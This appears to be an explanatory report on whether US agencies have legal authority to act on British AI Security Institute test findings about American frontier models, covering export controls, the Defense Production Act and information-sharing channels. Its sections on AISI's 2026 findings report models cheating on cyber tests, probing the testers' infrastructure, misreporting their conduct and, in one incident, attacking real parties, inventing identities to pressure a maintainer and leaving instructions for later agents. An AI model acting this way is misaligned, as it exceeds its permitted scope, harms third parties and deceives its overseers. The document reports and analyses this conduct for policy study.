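# Whether the United States government has legal power to act on foreign AI test findings

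## The question, the agencies and the need for a statute

Several governments now test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, including models made by American companies. If British or other allied testers tell US officials that an American model is dangerous, those officials can act only where some law lets them. No US agency has a general power to stop a dangerous model, but the government has several narrower powers, mostly under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Commerce Department used one of these powers in June 2026, when it forced two models made by the company Anthropic offline under export control law, which governs what may leave the country or pass to foreigners.

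That episode left even members of Congress unsure what the rules are. On 3 August five senators wrote to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, among others, to ask which legal authorities the administration meant to use against risky models and how a company could contest a restriction, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). As of 6 December 2026 no federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describe some of the pending proposals to change this. The president could veto any such bill, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) pointed out in November.

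### Models, weights and tests

The models at issue are frontier models. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, uses the term for general-purpose models at the cutting edge of capability, which developers often train with very large amounts of computing power (RUSI, 2026). A model that counts as frontier this year may not count next year, so each law has to set its own threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified measure of their hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

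A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off one customer or all of them at any time. Others publish the weights, and people then store copies on machines that the developer does not control and often cannot identify.

In a government safety test, officials get access to a model, give it dangerous tasks under controlled conditions and count how often it succeeds. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network built for the test. Others measure safeguards, meaning the refusals and filters that a developer puts between a dangerous capability and the public. Officials need both results because a model that can hack but reliably refuses to is less worrying, at least while its weights stay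 private, than one whose refusals any determined customer can get around with the right prompts.

### Two testing bodies without the power to give orders

The British tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It evaluates risks to national security and public safety and works with developers on fixes, and its tasks include sharing its findings with allies. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body to get access to it, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Within a week AISI had published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

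AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot order anyone to act on such a result, and it relies on companies to give it access to models voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticised both limits in a July report and called for a UK regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A British statute might get AISI better access, but it would not give US officials any new power over American companies.

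AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the unit's official name on its web page is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that page, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, works on voluntary standards, and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The page lists no power to compel a test or hold back a release.

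By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed to let CAISI examine models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The companies take part by agreement, so the headline's "subject to" is too strong.

CAISI is in the Commerce Department, as is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and can issue orders. In principle, CAISI could assess a British warning and pass it to BIS within the department. But any order BIS issued would be made under the export control statute and would have to meet its terms, however alarming the test result was.

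### Why an agency needs an act of Congress

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. A private company can do anything the law does not forbid, so an agency that wants to restrain the company has to point to a law that allows it to.

The President cannot fill the gap with an executive order, which is an instruction to the President's own officials. It can tell them how to use powers they already hold, or set up a voluntary programme for companies. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with a national steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court held that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither. Congress had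 considered giving the government a power of this kind in 1947 and refused, according to the official report of the case. The war and the looming strike did not make up for the missing statute, and a frightening test result would not either.

An official who wants to act on a warning about a model needs a statute that covers the specific action. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict many transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency. President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc., et al. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorise tariffs, as Lawfare reported.

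Recent presidents have drafted their AI orders with this limit in mind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial production for national defence, to require developers to report test results. President Trump's order of June 2026 invokes no particular statute. It allows developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

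The administration gave up less power through the disclaimer than it might seem. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have immediately blocked an attempt. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) likewise treats Congress as the only branch that can establish and fund an independent authority to test, and perhaps license, advanced models.

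Before the June order, people in Washington had been discussing an "FDA for AI". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says section 3(c) slammed the door on that idea. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new medicine off the market because Congress has made it illegal to sell one across state lines without the agency's approval. Congress has also required the Federal Aviation Administration to certify an aircraft as airworthy before an airline may fly it. In both industries the company has to supply the evidence, and the product can't be sold or flown if the agency does nothing. AI models have no equivalent requirement, so if every agency does nothing, the model comes out on the day the developer chose. An official who wants to prevent that has to find a law, and the facts to satisfy it, before then.

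The most thorough survey of existing law among those cited here is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while the Biden order was still in force. It compares existing statutes with a full oversight regime, in which the government would track and license AI hardware and license the creation and spread of frontier models. It concludes that existing powers cannot add up to such a regime. It reviews eleven groups of authorities, with the DPA, export controls and IEEPA among the more promising. The memorandum is dated on some points, but it rated new uses of export controls on AI as likely in the near future, and events in June 2026 bore that out.

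### Receiving, demanding, requesting, forbidding

A government can receive a warning, demand information, request a delay, or forbid an AI model's release or use. These actions require very different degrees of legal authority, but arguments about AI oversight often fail to distinguish them.

The United States government needs hardly any legal power to receive a warning. AISI can send CAISI a report, and the two can compare findings, subject to whatever secrecy rules apply. These exchanges don't change the developer's legal position.

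A demand for information, by contrast, requires a statute because the developer must answer or face a penalty. Section 705 of the DPA, for instance, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials may learn a great deal about a model this way, but the demand does not stop the developer from releasing it.

Officials can ask a developer to delay a release without any statute, and the developer can refuse, but such requests do work. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which recounts this, argues that such requests now amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress, because every developer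 has seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

That account of how companies behave is persuasive, though it rests on a handful of episodes in one summer. The legal position has not changed. The Brennan Center reads the voluntary scheme as apparently leaving developers free to release a model despite the government's concerns, at the risk of legal and financial backlash. The same goes for the "morally binding" safety commitment that technology executives signed in September, for which TechSpot found no mention of any penalty. If a developer refuses to cooperate, officials still have to find a legal power to forbid the release.

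To forbid means to give a developer an order that it is illegal to ignore. The government's powers differ depending on whether the order comes before or after a model's release. Pre-release authority is the legal power to require approval of a model or to block it before it reaches users. The FDA has this kind of power over medicines, but no agency has it over AI models in general. There is some legal basis for cutting off a model already in use. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a stated export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately and requires no public rulemaking. The June action against Anthropic took this form.

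### An invented case

The following case is invented. AISI tests a frontier model from an American developer and sends the results to the US government. The model, working unaided, broke into a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. AISI's staff also got past the model's safeguards in every trial.

(Six out of ten is a rough figure. With so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate stretches from about 26% to 88%. Even the bottom of that range would be bad news for a company with a network to defend.)

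What Washington can do depends heavily on where the model is when the report arrives, so the case comes in three versions:

- **Version A.** The developer plans to release the model in ten days. Its weights are on the developer's own servers and the public has no access yet.
- **Version B.** The developer already serves the model online, to customers in the United States and abroad. The weights have not left its servers.
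- **Version C.** The developer has published the weights, and anyone in the world can download them.

In version A, a delay would protect everyone, but the lack of pre-release authority also matters most there. In version B, the developer can shut the model off within minutes if it chooses to or if someone can compel it. Version C is the hardest because the developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall copies that other people have already made, and an order to the developer cannot recall them either.

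For an official with AISI's report on the desk, the worth of any given law comes down to four questions.

1. What triggers it? A statute may require an export, a declared emergency or an actual incident. A test result is none of these by itself, and in version A nobody outside has yet been harmed or even had access.
2. Whom does it bind? An order to the developer may be enough in versions A and B. In version C the people who matter include strangers with a copy of the weights, many of them outside the country.
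3. How fast does it work? Ten days is too short for an ordinary public rulemaking, with its notice and comment period. An is-informed letter fits easily: Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the one it received, by Spencer Fane's account.
4. Does it protect users inside the United States? Export controls and IEEPA both depend on some foreign element, while a model that breaks into company networks is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. The June letter restricted access by foreign nationals only. Americans lost access as well because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, and a developer that could check might have kept the model running for every American customer.

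## How a British or allied finding reaches Washington and what it can support

A warning from AISI can reach Washington through the developer, CAISI, the intelligence services or publication. These routes have different secrecy rules, and none obliges a US agency to respond. AISI first needs access to the model, which the White House briefly obstructed in September 2026.

### Access, and the dispute of September 2026

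AISI tests unreleased American models because their makers let it. It lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI from September 2025, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and an agreement with Microsoft from May 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

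Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so this could have been one company's decision about one model.

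On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

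If the policy was that old, it might also explain the handling of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government on wider access for domestic and international partners. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, which prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But that model came out three weeks before anyone reported the request, and Politico and Reuters both described a request, not an order. The public accounts don't establish why Anthropic restricted the model.

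The request had no legal force of its own, so OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have refused it. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to advise the President on cyber policy, and the office has no general power to give orders to private companies. None of the press accounts mentions a statute, licence requirement or penalty behind the request. But both companies knew that BIS might be able to get the same result by order. In June it had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and a tester employed by the British government is also a foreign user.

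The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It came 17 days after the Politico story. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access as restored, but thought AISI could no longer take it for granted. That seems right, because the White House made and withdrew the request informally and could make it again at any time.

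A renewed request would matter most in version A of the invented case, where the model is ten days from release. If US testers go first and take more than ten days, AISI won't see the model before its release, and Washington will have no British warning to act on. AISI could test the public service as a customer in version B and download the weights in version C.

Other allied testers have had less access than AISI. The Next Web reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks and had no access to Mythos 5.1.

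### From AISI to the developer

The developer is the natural first recipient of a finding, since it can fix the model. An access agreement is a contract that can limit what AISI does with what it learns. English law also protects commercial secrets that a company shares in confidence for a limited purpose. A British civil servant who passes on details of an unreleased model without permission could therefore put AISI in breach and end the goodwill its access depends on.

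No general federal statute requires a developer to forward a British warning to the federal government, though some state laws require reports of certain incidents to state officials. The developer may tell CAISI under its own voluntary agreement, fix the problem without reporting it, or do neither.

A quick fix improves safety but can make a later order harder to support. Suppose that in version A the developer strengthens its filters on day four. AISI's finding that its staff got past the safeguards in every trial would then apply to a product that nobody will release. The result of 6 break-ins in 10 runs may still hold, because filters don't remove the underlying skill, but an official would need a new safeguard test before relying on the report.

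### From AISI to CAISI

The main instrument here is a memorandum of understanding that the British technology secretary and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed on 1 April 2024. It set up a partnership between the two countries' AI Safety Institutes, as AISI and CAISI were then called. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary, the institutes "intend to":

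- develop a shared approach to evaluating models
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research and explore exchanges of staff
- share information across the breadth of their activities, in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts

Governments write "intend to" to record a plan without creating a legal duty. The minister also used "intend" when speaking to Parliament (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes information-sharing, close cooperation and exchanges of experts. The official summary includes no deadline for passing on a finding and no duty to reply to one. The two governments later signed another memorandum, the "technology prosperity deal", which also sets out how they intend to collaborate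 on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

A third instrument, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates from 9 November 2026. Its signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call might lead a company to issue an alert that eventually reaches Washington, but it imposes no obligations on US agencies.

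None of these instruments requires a US agency to respond to a foreign finding, so a lawsuit based on them would not force a response. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a court can compel an agency to act only where the law requires it to take a particular, discrete action. If CAISI left a British warning unread for a month, that would be a diplomatic problem and perhaps a scandal, but CAISI would not have breached any legal duty created by these arrangements.

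The 2024 memorandum's reference to contracts may matter more than the missing deadline. If a developer gave AISI access on the condition that the results stay between them, AISI needs the developer's consent to share those results with CAISI. Joint testing avoids this problem because the developer deals with both institutes from the start. AISI records joint pre-release tests with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. In July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

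The Kimi K3 work shows that the channel still functioned two years later, under a different president. It is weaker evidence of what would happen with a finding against an American company, because CAISI would then be helping to build a case against one of its voluntary partners.

US officials who receive a finding have their own secrecy duties. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authorisation, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential commercial information. CAISI can therefore keep a British report from the public, but an agency that wants to publish the test results to explain an order must first check what it may lawfully reveal.

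President Trump's order of June 2026 also limits what CAISI can do with a finding, since it leaves the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as frontier models and creates no licensing power. CAISI can confirm a British result, brief other agencies and ask the developer for changes, but it can't require a model to pass a test before release.

### Through the intelligence services

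Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence under the UKUSA agreement since 1946, through what are now GCHQ and the NSA. AISI says it already works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre on using frontier AI for cyber defence. A finding about hacking that is shared through GCHQ can reach the NSA, whose director applies the June order's classified measure of hacking ability, so this may be a better route than CAISI for such findings.

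Classification can limit who in the United States sees a British finding. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, presumes that national security would be damaged by unauthorised disclosure of information that a foreign government supplied expecting it to be kept confidential. US agencies must protect that information at least as strictly as the government that supplied it. Cleared officials can read a secret British report and act on it, but they usually can't show it to a developer's engineers, who would need the details to fix the model or dispute the result.

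An agency could ask the British government to declassify the key results, or CAISI could repeat the test and the agency could cite the American result. Repeating the test would also address some of the problems of proof discussed below, if CAISI has access to the model.

American intelligence agencies have one duty to respond to a warning. Under a 2015 directive, an agency that learns of a specific, credible threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must try to warn the intended victim. The directive would rarely apply to a test result about what a model could do if misused, because there is no specific attacker or victim in such a result.

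### By publication

Anyone in Washington can read AISI's website, and publication gets around most of the problems of consent and clearance once AISI has settled them on its side. AISI does publish unflattering results about American models. On 28 September, four days after the White House request became public, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's list of posts. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.)

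Sometimes the British government publishes a warning itself. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee two passages from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, and promised to release the rest that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. In one passage AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A letter like that can influence a political debate, but it offers little basis for an order against a company, because the quoted passages name no model and report no test.

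The two findings that AISI published in the summer of 2026 are much closer to what an agency would need.

### AISI's findings of July and August 2026

In July AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating on cyber tests had tried to cheat without being prompted to. The tests require a model to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. For instance, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that were not the target.

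AISI used another language model to read the record of each run and flag cheating. It checked this monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each of the five models did 475 runs. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably too big to be chance, but the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

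When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In one case, AISI had set an impossible task by mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

The August finding, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), was more serious. AISI ran an experiment comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking tests, with a total of 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs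 within an hour.

AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in the same run. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions, though it said several cases came close.

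Mythos 5 did 43 of the runs and misbehaved in nine, or about one in five. That rate is not the chance that Mythos 5 attacks strangers when someone gives it a hard task, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but, as OpenAI points out in its own account, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI acknowledges all this and says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

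AISI notified GitHub, an American company, and the GitHub users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, and planned an outside review with the American research group METR. Its public account does not mention notifying any US agency, and none of the coverage cited here reports a US agency acting on either finding. The Straits Times reported that President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but the article does not link this statement to AISI's work.

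### What makes a finding usable

A US agency that wants to base an order on a British finding should first establish which model AISI tested. Developers update models often, and a pre-release version may differ from the one that customers get. Even versions with the same name can differ greatly. In the July incident, AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that it says are not commercially available. Results like these are good evidence of what the model can do at its most capable, but an order that restricts the commercial version also needs evidence that customers could get the same behaviour from it. In the invented case, AISI supplied that evidence by getting past the safeguards in every trial, provided the developer hasn't changed the safeguards since.

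The finding also depends on how the test was set up. The cheating results show that a model that finds the answer online can look like a skilled hacker. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. A US official should still ask for the transcripts of the six successful break-ins, because if two of them turn out to be shortcuts, the finding drops from 6 in 10 to 4 in 10. Limits on computing power can have the opposite effect and make a model look less capable than it is. AISI has shown that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a British and an American lab could honestly report different results for the same model.

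Results can also differ by chance. If CAISI repeated the invented test and the model broke in 3 times out of 10, the developer's lawyers would surely call it a failed replication. But if the true success rate were about 45% in both labs, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would still turn up about a quarter of the time. Pooling the runs gives 9 successes in 20, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 68%. Even near the low end of that range, a model that breaks into the test network a quarter of the time is a serious worry, and the official can defend that claim more easily than "60%".

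CAISI should be able to rerun a British test easily enough from a technical standpoint. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. A shortage of staff may be the bigger constraint. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in The Next Web, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

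Finally, the agency needs AISI's permission to use the report, and the developer's consent if the access agreement requires it. Asking for the developer's consent would alert the company that an order may be coming, which in version A could tempt it to release early.

### Who has to decide

However good a British report is, a US agency has to make its own decision. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in 2004. A 1996 statute required established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors that would otherwise be at a serious disadvantage, and left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide where that was true. For some parts of the network, the FCC handed the decision to state utility commissions.

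The court struck this arrangement down. It held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own staff, but may delegate them to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", only with affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. It reasoned in part that when an outsider decides, voters and courts can't easily tell who is responsible, and that an outsider might not share the agency's national perspective. The sovereigns in that case were American states, and the argument looks at least as strong against a foreign government, which answers to a different electorate.

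The court accepted that outsiders can gather facts and give advice, provided the agency makes the final decision itself. AISI's reports fall well within that exception. BIS could read a report, ask CAISI to check it, and then explain in its own words why the facts meet the terms of the export control statute. But unless Congress had authorised it, BIS could not adopt a rule automatically requiring a licence for any model that fails AISI's tests. If an official signed an order based on a British cover note without looking at the tests, the order's legality would be less clear, and the developer's lawyers would have an argument against it in court.

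The agency therefore needs facts that it can check for itself. In version C, CAISI can download the weights and start testing the same day. In version A, the weights and the developer's own test results are on the company's servers. If the company won't cooperate, the agency needs a law that can compel the company to disclose what it knows.

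## Compelling a developer to disclose: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the main federal statute officials could use to make a developer disclose what it knows about a model. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports of safety tests, and President Trump cancelled that requirement on 20 January 2025. The Act still grants this power, but most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

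Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could steer industry towards military needs. Congress let four of its seven original parts lapse in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the three remaining parts, Title I lets the President put defence contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains the general provisions, including the power to gather information.

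Presidents of both parties have stretched the Act well beyond weapons. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, blames an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". In October 2026 President Trump invoked the Act to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. The Act's definition of national defense also covers protecting critical infrastructure, so it plausibly covers a model that can break into bank or power company networks.

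### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the President to obtain information from any person, including by subpoena, to require reports and record-keeping, to inspect premises and property, and to take sworn testimony. The President has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly uses it to survey industries that matter for defence. BIS last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

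If a developer ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term and the contempt powers seriously.

In version A of the invented case, where the model is ten days from release, an official could ask for the developer's own hacking tests, a list of the safeguards it has changed since AISI's test, and the release plan. The right to inspect "property" might even let government testers run the model on the developer's servers. That is a strained reading of a provision about books, records and premises, and a developer would probably challenge it in court.

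The statute also restricts what officials can ask. Someone with authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency". If CAISI already holds AISI's report, the developer could object to a demand for the same results. But AISI doesn't have the developer's internal tests or latest safeguards, so an official should use the report to work out what is missing and ask for that.

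Commerce must keep the answers confidential if the developer asks, unless the President determines that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of national defence. To send the answers to AISI for comment, an official would therefore need the developer's consent or that determination.

### What expires on 11 December

As of 6 December 2026, section 705 and Title I are both in force. The Act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has lately extended it a few months at a time. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), set the current expiry date. The President signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

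As of 30 November, Congress had still not passed a replacement. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, describes another short stopgap as the most likely outcome. That stopgap could extend the Act again, as the last one did. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

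Congress has missed the deadline before. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A lapse stops agencies from issuing new priority contracts, but work under existing ones can continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

The effect of a lapse on section 705 is less clear. Its text gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from expiry. A government lawyer would argue that the two-year clause means nothing if section 705 expires with everything else. The developer's lawyer would reply that the section exists only to enforce and administer the Act, and that a lapse leaves little to administer except old contracts and orders. The developer seems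 to have the better argument against a new demand about a new model, so an official would do well to send the demand before the Act lapses.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

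These companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 11.6 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

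The order cited the DPA without naming a section, but the Institute for Law & AI concludes from the order's wording and later Commerce statements that section 705 was the main basis. Commerce began to require reports by 29 January 2024, the day Boak (2024) covered the plan in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. It did not publish a rule first.

The order didn't mention foreign testers, and its wording left unclear whether a developer had to report a bad result from one. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of tests "that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, including biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. AISI's hacking test covers one of these dangers, but AISI conducted it, not the developer. Once NIST had issued its guidance, the duty would have covered a model's performance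 in relevant red-teaming "based on" that guidance, whoever did the testing. AISI uses its own methods, so a developer could still have argued that AISI's results fell outside the duty.

Commerce would probably have learned some of the finding anyway. A developer that strengthened its filters after AISI got past them would have had to describe the new filters if they were among its measures "to meet safety objectives". An alert official would then have asked what prompted the change. The US institute already had the results of the joint British and American tests of late 2024. The gap mattered most when AISI tested alone and the developer did not want to disclose the result.

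### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS tried to make these demands permanent. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule that would have required quarterly reports from American companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The rule would also have covered large computing clusters. Reports would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.

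The quarterly filing was only a notice that the company had something to report. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The questions could cover red-team results and, unlike the order, were not limited to tests the company had conducted. They could also cover other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. They could therefore cover a British finding in the developer's files, but BIS would have to ask for it.

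The weakness of this system was its speed. Suppose AISI's report reached the developer on 15 July, just after it had filed, and the developer left the finding for the next quarter:

| Step | Date | Days since the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the finding | 15 July | 0 |
| Next quarterly notice; BIS sends questions the same day | 15 October | 92 |
| Deadline for the developer's answers | 14 November | 122 |
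| Deadline for clarifications, if BIS asks the same day | 21 November | 129 |

The longest delay is therefore about four months, plus the time BIS takes to write its questions. In version A, the model would have been public for 112 days when the first answers arrived. The rule might still have helped, because BIS would have known about a large training run months before the model was ready and could have sent a separate demand when it heard about AISI's result. But the quarterly schedule did not require a developer to notify Commerce of an alarming finding on the day it received it.

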